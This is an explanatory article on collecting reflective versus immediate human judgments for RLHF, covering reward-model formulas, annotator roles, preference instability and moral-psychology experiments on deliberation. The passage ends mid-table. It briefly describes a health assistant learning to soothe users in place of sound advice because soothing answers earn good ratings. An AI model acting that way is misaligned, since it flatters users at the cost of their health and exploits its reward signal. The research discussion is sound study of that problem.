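# Collecting reflective rather than immediate judgments in human feedback data

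## What a preference label records, and what reflection could add

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a rule or test with a program, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tact of a refusal. Annotators, the people who supply the judgments, may be paid workers, experts or members of the public. In large projects, they typically see each comparison once, and nobody asks them later whether they still think the same.

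A developer could instead collect the judgments that the same people reach after more thought, such as after sleeping on the question, reading a page of facts or a list of faults in each answer, or spending an hour with people who disagree. What this could add depends on whether and how people revise their ordinary judgments after making them.

### From a choice to a score

Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. Finally, they have the language model generate many outputs, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When several annotators have judged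 the same pair, someone also has to combine their judgments, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) counts this as a separate step. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, learn from the same data without a separate reward model.

Current language models also learn the question-and-answer format through instruction tuning, and another training stage rewards them for answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics. Training on human preferences covers the rest, which Lambert describes as largely style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

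A preference label records one judgment, either that one output is better than another or a rating of a single output. Usually an annotator reads a prompt and two outputs side by side and picks one. Lambert describes several places where labels are collected, including tools for paid workers, the ChatGPT interface (which has shown some users two answers at once), the public comparison site Arena, and plain thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Many tools also ask how strong the preference is. An early interface at Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but the researchers reduced the answers to a win or a loss before they trained the reward model. A win is only relative, so the chosen output may still be wrong if the annotator found the other one worse.

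Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent. A lead of one point gives A 73 percent, and a lead of three points 95 percent. Only the gap counts: add ten to both scores and the probability stays where it was. Developers then adjust the scores to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, by minimising for each label the loss

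$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores A one point higher than B. A label preferring A produces a loss of 0.31 and a small correction to the model, while a label preferring B produces a loss of 1.31 and a larger correction.

Suppose one annotator chose B after ten seconds, and another chose B after ten minutes, having looked up the facts. Both labels enter the formula as the same two scores in the same order, so they produce the same correction. The formula has no term for the time taken, what the annotator knew, or how the annotator reached the choice. Standard preference datasets do not yet log response time either, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026).

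Unless developers use the extra information to weight or discard labels, reflection can affect the reward model only if it changes annotators' choices. If seven in ten annotators prefer A at first sight, a reward model that fits them exactly puts A ahead by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85 points. If only three in ten still prefer A after reading a page of facts, A falls behind by the same amount, and training pushes the system the other way. If the page changes nobody's choice, the developer pays for it but gets the same reward model.

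### Immediate and reflective judgments

An immediate judgment is the answer a person gives on first reading, with no added time, information or discussion. It can still take several minutes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took 419 seconds for a simple choice between two long responses to a deliberately hard question. A choice made right after seven minutes of reading is still an immediate judgment.

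A reflective judgment is the answer the same person gives after a stated process of consideration. The process matters because an annotator could give different answers after waiting a day, reading a pharmacist's note, seeing an AI-written critique of both outputs, or discussing the question with six strangers, and nothing makes one of these *the* reflective answer. People often have no settled view to report. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes preferences as forming through reflection when people meet a new situation, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that being asked partly forms them. A developer who advertises "reflective labels" without describing the process therefore tells a buyer very little. A buyer could examine a more specific claim, such as "labels given after a 200-word note by a pharmacist, with both answers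 still on screen."

Asking annotators the same question again does not by itself make their answers reflective. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same side in only 68 percent of them, though nobody had given them anything new to think about.

Two invented cases bring out what consideration can and cannot do.

In the *blood-pressure example*, a user writes that they have felt well for months and asks whether they can stop taking the drug their doctor prescribed for high blood pressure. Answer A warmly congratulates the user, agrees that feeling well is a good sign, and suggests trying a few weeks without the tablets. Answer B is less pleasant. It explains that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so the user can't tell much about it from feeling well, and that good readings may be due to the drug.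 It advises the user to keep taking the tablets and speak to the prescriber first. B is medically sounder, but an annotator who doesn't know that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms has little besides tone to judge by, and A's tone is better.

Two papers on RLHF describe this kind of failure in general terms. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that a health assistant could learn to soothe patients rather than give advice that would serve their long-term health, because soothing answers earn good immediate ratings. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) attributes the problem to timing, since developers collect judgments during the interaction, before its consequences appear. Both papers give reasons to expect the problem, but neither estimates how common it is.

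In the *assisted-dying example*, a user asks a chatbot what it thinks about legalising assisted dying. One answer states a view and gives reasons for it. The other sets out the main arguments on each side and declines to take a side. The annotator has to judge whether a chatbot should state a view on such a question, not whether assisted dying should be legal. A hurried annotator may well confuse the two and pick the answer that states a view because they agree with that view. Reflection could clear up that confusion, but it would not necessarily produce agreement, since two people who know all the facts and have thought for a week may still disagree about how much influence a chatbot should have.

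In the blood-pressure example, we can check the labels against evidence independent of the annotator's judgment to see whether a process improved them. In the assisted-dying example, a process can change the labels without that change alone showing an improvement.

### What annotators are for

Whether a developer should want the reflective answer depends on why the developer is asking annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles that RLHF projects tend to conflate, though each calls for running the project differently. Annotators may *extend* the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for. They may give *evidence*, either about a fact or about what the public thinks. Or they may hold *authority*, meaning that their choice settles the matter because of who they are, whether or not the designers agree.

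| Role | Whom to recruit | A fitting question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement among annotators | One verdict per pair |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this answer true? | By agreement among annotators | One verdict per pair |
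| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | By neither method, since real disagreement is part of the finding | The share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | By neither method | Open; majority rule is a starting point |

Coyne does not discuss slow and fast judgments, but the roles have fairly direct consequences for them.

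Under extension, only the designers' reflection counts. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They screened candidate annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75 percent. An annotator in such a project does well to reread the instructions, but time spent working out a personal position on assisted dying is wasted, and may do harm if it leads the annotator away from what the designers want. If anyone should slow down, it is the few people who write the instructions and the reference labels, which would add little to the project's cost. Coyne makes one exception, allowing a project to borrow its design from the evidence role when the designers simply want the answer to be medically right.

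In the blood-pressure example, the label is evidence about a fact, and Coyne puts a question about medication dosage in the same category. Reflection is valuable here only if it makes the label more accurate, so who gives the label can matter more than how they reach it. A pharmacist's first answer may well be more accurate than the one a layperson reaches after an hour of careful thought.

Public opinion can mean what people think now or what they would think after considering a question. If a developer wants to know what people find offensive today, asking a sample to study the matter for an afternoon distorts the measurement, because the rest of the public has not done so. If the developer wants to estimate what the public would think after considering the question, a sample has to consider it first.

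Coyne places political controversies under the authority role, and the assisted-dying example fits best there. In his account, annotators gain authority when they form a random or representative group, like a small legislature, and the designers agree to accept its decisions. Reflection then matters for legitimacy, because a group that hasn't debated or heard evidence, as legislatures and juries do before they vote, has a weaker claim to be obeyed. But voters are entitled to vote even if they haven't thought hard, and a company that writes the briefing papers takes back part of the decision it gave away. Coyne makes a similar complaint about training annotators on worked examples, which he thinks suppresses the independence that authority requires. When annotators have this role, any reflective process therefore has to be free of steering by the designers.

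Annotators are often not told which role to take. InstructGPT's annotators were told to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne points out that this didn't tell them whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also cites findings that people sometimes override their own judgment to instil a norm in the system they are training. Telling such a group to think carefully would not solve this, since each member would still be answering a different question. Coyne proposes splitting the judgment into parts and designing a separate process for each. In the blood-pressure example, that would mean asking one group which answer is medically sound and another which has the better tone, and slowing down only the group that needs it.

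### The case for first impressions

Besides the cost, there are good reasons not to slow annotators down. Users don't deliberate either. They read an answer once, then act on it or close the window. If a system is trained on considered judgments, people could admire its answers on reflection but stop using it. Even sound medical advice doesn't help if it is so cold that the reader stops reading. For tone, the immediate reaction is close to what the developer wants to measure.

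The point is stronger for matters of taste. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different language model, and asks which is better. He uses them to illustrate that preferences are for cases with no right answer. It is hard to see what an hour of study would correct here. If a reader liked the first poem at once and then talked themselves into preferring the second, their new preference is not obviously truer than the old one.

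Response time may also carry information. Psychologists often describe a choice with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy impressions in favour of A or B accumulate until the total reaches a threshold on one side. If the impressions favour A at an average rate $v$ (the drift) and the threshold has height $b$, the probability of choosing A is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula again, without the response time. A strong preference means a large $v$ and a quick finish, so a ten-second choice may express a firm preference and a ten-minute choice near-indifference. Echenique and colleagues prove that response times allow a developer to recover the average preference of a group whose members differ, which choices alone do not. But their evidence comes from simulated data and from people choosing between earlier and later rewards, not from comparisons of AI outputs. Kaufmann,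 Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried response times on MultiPref, a real dataset of such comparisons from 227 crowdworkers, and found them no use as a signal of preference strength. They suspect that the extra questions each worker had to answer added noise to the timings.

In the model, a choice can also take long for two different reasons. The preference may be weak (small $v$), or the person may demand more before deciding (large $b$). Asking for more care presumably raises $b$. With $v = 0.2$, doubling $b$ from 1 to 2 raises the probability of choosing A from 60 to 69 percent and makes the average decision nearly four times as long. This helps if A is the better answer. But in the blood-pressure example, the annotator drifts towards A out of ignorance, so more time with the same information makes the wrong choice more likely. Only something that changes the drift, such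 as learning that the condition has no symptoms, can reverse this tendency. Real people may use the extra time to remember a fact or notice a contradiction, which the simple model leaves out.

Evidence on how annotators read doesn't clearly support either side. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred except where the reader moved the mouse. Readers went back to some part of the text in 54 percent of trials. They mostly returned to the answer they ended up choosing, which looks more like confirming a decision than testing it. They also tended to skip the later parts of answers, so they could easily miss a warning in the last sentence of a medical answer. Annotators who reread an answer agreed with one another more often, while longer reading times were associated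 with less agreement. This doesn't show that reading slowly harms judgment, because hard pairs take longer and also divide people. But it does mean that a developer can't identify the carefully considered labels in a dataset just by selecting those that took longest.

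## Choosing which judgments to slow down, and measuring how they change

Reading time doesn't identify the considered labels, so a developer needs another way to decide which judgments deserve more effort. The simplest is to ask the same person the same question again later. If an annotator prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday, without any new information, Monday's label was weak evidence of what the annotator thinks.

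### Answers without settled opinions

Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the two sets of answers were so weakly related that many people might as well have answered at random. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the question. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

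The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder condition in 1995. People often have values that bear on a question but no existing ranking of the options, so they construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. This is why someone may choose A over B but give B the higher number when rating them, or react differently to "90 percent survival" and "10 percent mortality." A constructed preference carries some information about what the person cares about, but it may change on another day if different considerations come to mind.

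Ghafouri and colleagues sort preference labels into four categories along these lines. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In each example, one annotator gave the same reply different scores.

| Category | Example | Reason for the classification | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 | A greeting offers nothing to have a preference about | Exclude, or give less weight |
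| Constructed preference | Scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | The reply can look balanced or evasive | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artifact | Scored a reply that only repeated the user's words 47 and 1 | The annotator probably didn't read it on one occasion | Fix the task, or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Scored a reply agreeing with a political statement 63 and 85 | The annotator seems to have a real view that hasn't settled | Use for training, and preserve differences between people |

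Most genuine preferences should be steadier than the one in the table, and the proposed tests rely on this. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it without changing its meaning, or swap the order of the two answers. For repeats over time, annotator $a$ gets the score

$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{\text{repeated questions that } a \text{ answers the same way}}{\text{all repeated questions put to } a}$$

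so someone who flips a coin between two options scores about 0.5. On a 100-point scale, two scores within 15 points of each other count as the same. Ghafouri and colleagues take instability over time as a sign of non-attitudes, sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences, and sensitivity to order as a sign of careless work. They also suggest checking whether someone takes a coherent position across different questions about the same value.

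None of these tests can detect a mistake that an annotator makes consistently. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will pass them all. So will the uninformed annotator in the blood-pressure example, who prefers the unsound answer every time, even a month later. Re-asking identifies unstable labels, but it misses some of the labels that most need reflection.

### How much inconsistency is there?

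Few existing datasets allow these tests, because the same annotator rarely judges the same output twice. PRISM contains some repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20 percent) were inconsistent. But the rate depends heavily on which pairs one counts. In a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, with the same cut-off for similarity, 55 percent were inconsistent.

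They then read the 44 inconsistent cases in which prompt, reply and chatbot were all identical, and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The resulting 57 percent share of non-attitudes applies only to these cases, not to preference labels in general, because the analysis left out every case in which the annotator had been consistent. The coders also decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. PRISM's participants scored replies during conversations, so something earlier in the conversation may have affected how they scored a greeting.

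Ghafouri and colleagues also analyzed a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximally harmful). Nobody rated a request twice, so the researchers first compared each person's ratings of requests with similar meanings. They judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent, and 16.7 percent of annotators' paired ratings on these differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms," and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms." But a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the annotators may not have considered them equivalent. On average, they rated the request about ignoring alarms 80 and the other 65.

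To measure inconsistency across the whole dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed for each annotator and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the annotator's ratings}}$$

where the random sets are as large as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated requests. The half of the annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than the other half. The researchers also simulated small annotation projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators per request and taking the majority verdict on whether the request scored above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict for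 18.6 percent of requests and moves mean ratings by over 13 points.

The figures of 18.6 percent and 13 points both seem to overstate the effect of filtering. According to the paper's appendix, filtering out the less consistent half in the simulation flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11 percent. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts, and one gets close to 18.6 percent only by adding the two counts. The 13 points are the gap between the halves. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall mean by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

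A more basic problem is that the ratio may not measure inconsistency at all. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting request, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and chose the final 150 to cover the whole range, so an attentive annotator should give varied ratings within a theme. Suppose one annotator scores everything that mentions self-harm at 90, while another gives 10 to a worried parent's question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods. The ratio will tend to class the first annotator as consistent and the second as inconsistent. This could also explain why the "consistent" half seemed stricter, if many annotators in it were reacting to the topic and not to the details of the request.

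### Drop the annotator, or ask again?

Even with a better measure, removing inconsistent people would often be a mistake, because instability depends so much on the question. The clearest evidence comes from a study of moral choices, not of AI outputs. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, which analyzed data from 52 people, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make the repeats harder to spot.

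On three easy pairs, people made their own usual choice at least 99 percent of the time. On three contested pairs, they did so only 86 to 88 percent of the time. These percentages are higher than the rate at which two answers from the same person would agree. Someone who makes their usual choice with probability $s$ gives different answers on two random occasions with probability $2s(1-s)$, which is 24 percent for $s = 0.86$. After allowing for differences between people, the same group that was almost perfectly stable on the easy pairs changed its answers about 20 percent of the time on the contested ones. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs, so a developer who required perfect stability would have had to exclude nearly everyone.

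A participant's choices tended to be less stable when a model of their priorities scored the two patients about equally. After each choice, a window asked participants to confirm it or go back, but on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2 percent of the time.

Filtering people also changes whose judgments count. This may be acceptable if the annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, since the designers can replace anyone who doesn't apply the policy reliably. But if the annotators have authority, removing those who waver is more like taking away their vote. Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted their inconsistency ratio to any useful degree, and no separate cluster of bad annotators. They also leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

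Asking the same question again keeps the annotator in the dataset and yields more information. An annotator who picks A three times out of four probably has a weak preference for A, and a developer can train on that. For greetings, it makes more sense to drop the question for all annotators.

Annotators' own statements about how strongly they feel may help to pick out the labels worth revisiting. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study in which ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons after three days, also broke the results down by strength of preference:

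| Original answer | Same side three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Random answers would repeat the earlier choice 50 percent of the time if annotators had to choose a side. Here they could also answer "about the same," which counts as not repeating the choice, so the 58.6 percent may be better than it looks. Annotators repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, as one would expect, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six, even before allowing for all 75 comparisons coming from ten people. They also didn't repeat a quarter of their "much better" answers. The researchers responded by testing their models only on the strong preferences, which makes the test cleaner. But a developer who wants reflective labels might instead spend the extra effort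 on the slight preferences, which a relevant fact could easily change.

Measuring disagreement between annotators is easier than asking the same annotators again, but can't replace it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who rated how similar two AI responses were agreed only modestly with one another. Yet each annotator's ratings were highly stable when they rated the same pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Similarity ratings may be steadier than preferences, but these results show that people can disagree with one another even when each has a settled answer.

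For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's questions, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session. They want 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but this is too few to judge individuals with much confidence. If someone's true rate of repeating their choices is 70 percent, the rate measured from 20 repeats will typically fall between 50 and 90 percent. Pooling repeats across annotators gives a more precise rate for each type of question. For example, 400 repeats of medical comparisons would be enough to estimate the rate for those questions to within about five percentage points.

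A developer can then decide, question by question, where to ask people for more thought. Unstable judgments on substance are good candidates, and so are stable judgments by people who probably lack a relevant fact. Strong, stable reactions to tone can stay as they are.

### Counting the changes that reflection causes

Suppose a developer shows annotators a critique (a written list of faults in an answer), and a quarter of them change their minds. Some would have done so anyway. To find out how many, the developer needs a re-ask control, a comparison group that answers the same question twice with nothing added in between.

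Annotators first answer the question, and the developer records their choices. The developer then randomly assigns them to see the critique or join the control group, and everyone answers again. The wait, wording and layout should be the same for both groups. If the critique takes three minutes to read, the critique group also gets three more minutes with the question. Adding a group that spends three minutes rereading the answers would help separate the effect of the critique from the effect of time.

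There are two ways to count the result. Gross change is the share of individual answers that differ between the first and second asking. Net change is the shift in the group's average or majority, after individual changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that in the blood-pressure example, 60 percent of each group first choose A, the pleasant but unsound answer, and that the critique points out that A treats feeling well as evidence of being well. These are invented results, as shares of each whole group:

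| | Re-ask control | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from A to B | 7% | 20% |
| Switch from B to A | 7% | 6% |
| Gross change | 14% | 26% |
| Net change towards B | 0 points | 14 points |

With the critique, 26 percent of the answers changed, but 14 percent change without it, so the *excess* gross change is only 12 points. Without the control, one might attribute the full 26 percent to the critique. The net shift towards B is larger, at 14 points, because the critique raised switching towards B by 13 points and lowered switching towards A by one point. Both changes help B, so they add together in the net figure, while in the gross figure the fall offsets part of the rise.

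For the reward model, the net change matters most. Support for A stays at 60 percent in the control group but falls to 46 percent in the critique group, which puts B ahead. Gross change is still useful to the developer because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the net figure. In the assisted-dying example, a briefing might lead 13 percent of annotators to switch in each direction. The majority would be unchanged, but 26 percent of annotators would have changed their answers, 12 points more than in the control group. That would matter a good deal to anyone training personalised systems.

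Small trials can mislead. The 95 percent margin of error on the 14-point net shift is about 9 points with 200 annotators in each group, but about 17 points with 50 in each group. With the smaller groups, the result would be compatible with no shift.

A control group is especially important when the developer selects people by their first answers. Extreme or one-sided answers are partly due to chance, and the chance part usually doesn't recur, so second answers tend to move back towards the average (regression to the mean). Suppose the developer shows the critique only to the 60 percent who chose A, hoping to correct them. In the re-ask control, 7 of every 60 people who chose A moved to B with no help, which is nearly 12 percent. The developer wouldn't see any chance movement from B to A, because they didn't re-ask the people who chose B. The same happens if a developer re-asks only people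 who said "much better," or re-asks only about pairs with a lopsided first vote.

The first answer can also influence the second. People may stick to a choice because they have recorded it, even if the critique would have persuaded them had they read it first. The closest evidence on preference labels concerns false records. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between AI responses, and in 200 trials the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one. Some participants didn't report the swap and justified the swapped response as their own choice. Others also missed the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had retained some trace of it. If people will defend a choice they never made because it is shown as theirs, a true record may well influence them too, though the experiment didn't test that.

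Hiding people's first answers when asking them again should weaken this pull, but they may remember what they chose. A developer can estimate the pull by adding a group that reads the critique *before* giving any answer. If 62 percent of this new group choose B but only 54 percent of the original critique group end up choosing it, having already answered may be holding some people back. The new group can't replace the others, because gross change can't be measured with only one answer per person. Being asked twice can also push people the other way, by suggesting that their first answer was wrong. The control group is also asked twice, so comparing the critique group with it removes at least part of that effect.

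### Agreement after people have seen the answer

After reflection, annotators often agree more with one another or with an expert. Whether the increase shows a gain in reliability depends on what they saw between their first and second judgments.

*DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from another kind of labelling, in which people classified messages from group discussions of chess puzzles, for instance by whether a message proposed a move or asked for a reason. Twelve trainees labelled 34 messages, looked at a set of reference labels, and then revised their own. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4 to 92.3 percent. The researchers warn that only the first figure measures independent agreement, because the second measures how far the trainees responded to the reference labels. A trainee who copied those labels would have scored 100 percent.

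Agreement on some labels was lower when 12 complete discussions were relabelled independently than when trainees had seen the reference. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For the purpose of a message, kappa was 0.92 after the trainees had seen the reference and 0.72 in the independent check. For whether a similar message would be useful coming from an AI facilitator, it was 0.84 and 0.61. For whether the writer sounded tentative, it did not drop (0.89 and 0.92). The messages were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agreement with a visible reference can be a poor guide to how people will label on their own.

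The same caution applies when a critique names the better answer and most annotators then choose it. A fairer test would give them new pairs with similar faults and no critique. If they notice that an answer treats feeling well as proof of health, they have learned something they can use. If they go back to choosing the warmer answer, their earlier agreement mostly reflected the critique they had just been shown.

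## Giving annotators more time

The simplest way to ask for a more considered judgment is to make annotators wait before they answer. The developer doesn't have to write a briefing or find an expert, and the wait doesn't expose annotators to new opinions that might steer them. But waiting doesn't force annotators to think, and those who do think may only find more reasons for their first answer. Psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments on whether time and thought change moral judgments, and the results give developers a rough idea of what to expect.

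### How experimenters change the amount of thought

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction on moral judgments* (Rehren, 2024) describes the usual methods. A deadline makes people answer within a set time, while an enforced delay makes them wait before answering. Other experimenters tell people to think carefully or to rely on intuition. Under cognitive load, people do a second task, such as memorising a pattern of dots, while they decide. Ego depletion tires them beforehand, for instance through stress or lost sleep.

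Most of these experiments compare a hurried group with an unhurried one and don't ask the same person twice. They therefore measure the net change in judgments, but not how many individual judgments would change with more time.

Many of the experiments test a theory that the psychologist Joshua Greene developed using dilemmas about runaway trolleys. In the *switch* dilemma, a trolley will kill five workmen unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* dilemma, you can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. People tend to accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the stranger. According to Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of pushing someone triggers a fast emotional reaction that supports the rule against killing. Counting the lives saved is slower and takes effort, but it can override that reaction.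 If the theory is right, hurried people will give more rule-based ("deontological") answers, and people with time to think will more often weigh the consequences and accept the sacrifice (the "utilitarian" answer).

Some early evidence came from response times. In cases like the footbridge, people who accept the sacrifice usually take longer than people who refuse it, as if they first felt an urge to refuse and then corrected it. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay objected that rare answers tend to be slow, whatever their content. Most people are strongly inclined not to push the stranger, so they refuse quickly. Those who accept are mainly people who found the choice close, and close choices take longer. In a dilemma where nearly everyone accepts the sacrifice, we should therefore expect the refusals to be slow.

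A fairer test compares how long the two answers take when people are equally likely to give either. Utilitarian answers should still take longer if people are correcting a first intuition, but not if the two considerations compete from the start. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports that Baron and Gürçay's meta-analysis of 26 experiments found that response time did not reliably predict which answer people give.

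To learn whether time changes answers, experimenters have to control how much time or thought participants give them. Greene and his colleagues tried this with cognitive load in 2008. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes how digits scrolled across the screen below the dilemma, and participants had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The load slowed utilitarian answers by 0.75 seconds and didn't slow the others, which fits the theory. But the 82 participants gave utilitarian answers just as often with the load as without it.

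### Hurried and unhurried answers to moral dilemmas

*Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) was among the first studies to directly control how long people had to answer. It gave ten dilemmas to 67 psychology students in Basel, who read each dilemma and then saw the question on a separate screen. Half had to answer within 8 seconds, and the other half had to wait 3 minutes before answering. In the three dilemmas where someone has to use physical force on a victim as the means of saving others, the hurried students gave the rule-based answer 52 percent of the time and the others 31 percent. In the other seven dilemmas, the two groups did not differ significantly.

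They repeated the experiment with 80 other students, but instead of setting time limits, they told one group to answer quickly and intuitively and the other to deliberate for as long as they liked. The result was almost the same, with 50 percent rule-based answers in the quick group and 32 percent in the slow one. Making students wait three minutes therefore had no more effect than inviting them to deliberate, even though the slow group took only 12 seconds on average after reading.

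Suter and Hertwig distracted a further group of 34 students for three minutes and then asked them for an intuitive answer. These students gave the rule-based answer 31 percent of the time, the same rate as the students who had deliberated for three minutes. Suter and Hertwig suggest that the distracted students thought about the question unconsciously, but the students' first emotional reaction may simply have faded. In either case, a delay changed the answers of people who were not deliberately thinking about the question, so a developer can't treat a changed answer as proof of deliberation.

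Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In their time experiment, 1,102 people answered four dilemmas, either within 35 seconds or after waiting at least 35 seconds. The dilemmas were the switch and footbridge cases, one about diverting deadly fumes from three hospital patients towards a single patient, and one about throwing an injured person out of a sinking lifeboat.

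| Dilemma | Accepted the sacrifice, 35-second limit | Accepted the sacrifice, 35-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% |

On average, the hurried group accepted slightly more sacrifices, the opposite of what Greene predicted, but the difference was not significant. Its margin of error is about four points either way, so the result is consistent with a shift of at most one point in the predicted direction. In the footbridge case, which should have suited the theory best, the difference was also opposite to the prediction, and it was large and significant.

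The other 311 participants, all students in Sweden, answered while remembering a number. Some were put under cognitive load with a seven-digit number, while the control group had something as easy as 112. Those under load accepted 46.0 percent of sacrifices, against 50.7 percent in the control group. This time the difference was in the direction Greene predicted, but it wasn't significant either. Participants in both experiments also chose between keeping a sum of money and giving it to charity, and neither time nor load made a significant difference.

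The null result on time is open to question, however, because the two conditions may have differed little in practice. Suter and Hertwig's students needed about 27 seconds to read a dilemma. If Tinghög and colleagues started the clock when the text appeared, as their description suggests, a 35-second limit left the typical reader several seconds to decide, and a 35-second wait forced little extra thought. People who naturally took about 35 seconds would have behaved much the same in both groups. The researchers did check that time pressure can induce hasty choices, using a puzzle about drawing jellybeans from a bowl, but in a separate session with a 7-second limit and a 20-second wait. We can't tell from that check whether 35 seconds had the same effect on the dilemmas.

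### Two meta-analyses and one small effect

Single experiments point both ways, so it helps to pool them. Two recent meta-analyses seem to disagree, since one found a significant effect and the other did not. Rehren's meta-analysis covers published English-language experiments with adults and some theses. It includes only judgments about what someone should do in a sacrificial dilemma, not what participants themselves would do or prefer. *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), by Fahrenwaldt, Olsen, Rahal and Fiedler, also covers experiments that manipulate intuition or reflection, and pools about twice as many studies from published and unpublished work.

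The two papers express their results in different units. Rehren uses Hedges' $g$, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of individual answers. The other paper uses an odds ratio, the odds of a rule-based answer on intuition divided by the odds after reflection. A standard approximation converts one to the other:

$$g \approx \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\ln(\text{OR})$$

The last two rows of the table make the two results comparable. In every row, a larger number means more support for Greene's prediction.

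| | Rehren | *Intuitive deontology?* |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 68, from 44 articles | 139, from 80 reports |
| Separate effects | 109 | 731 |
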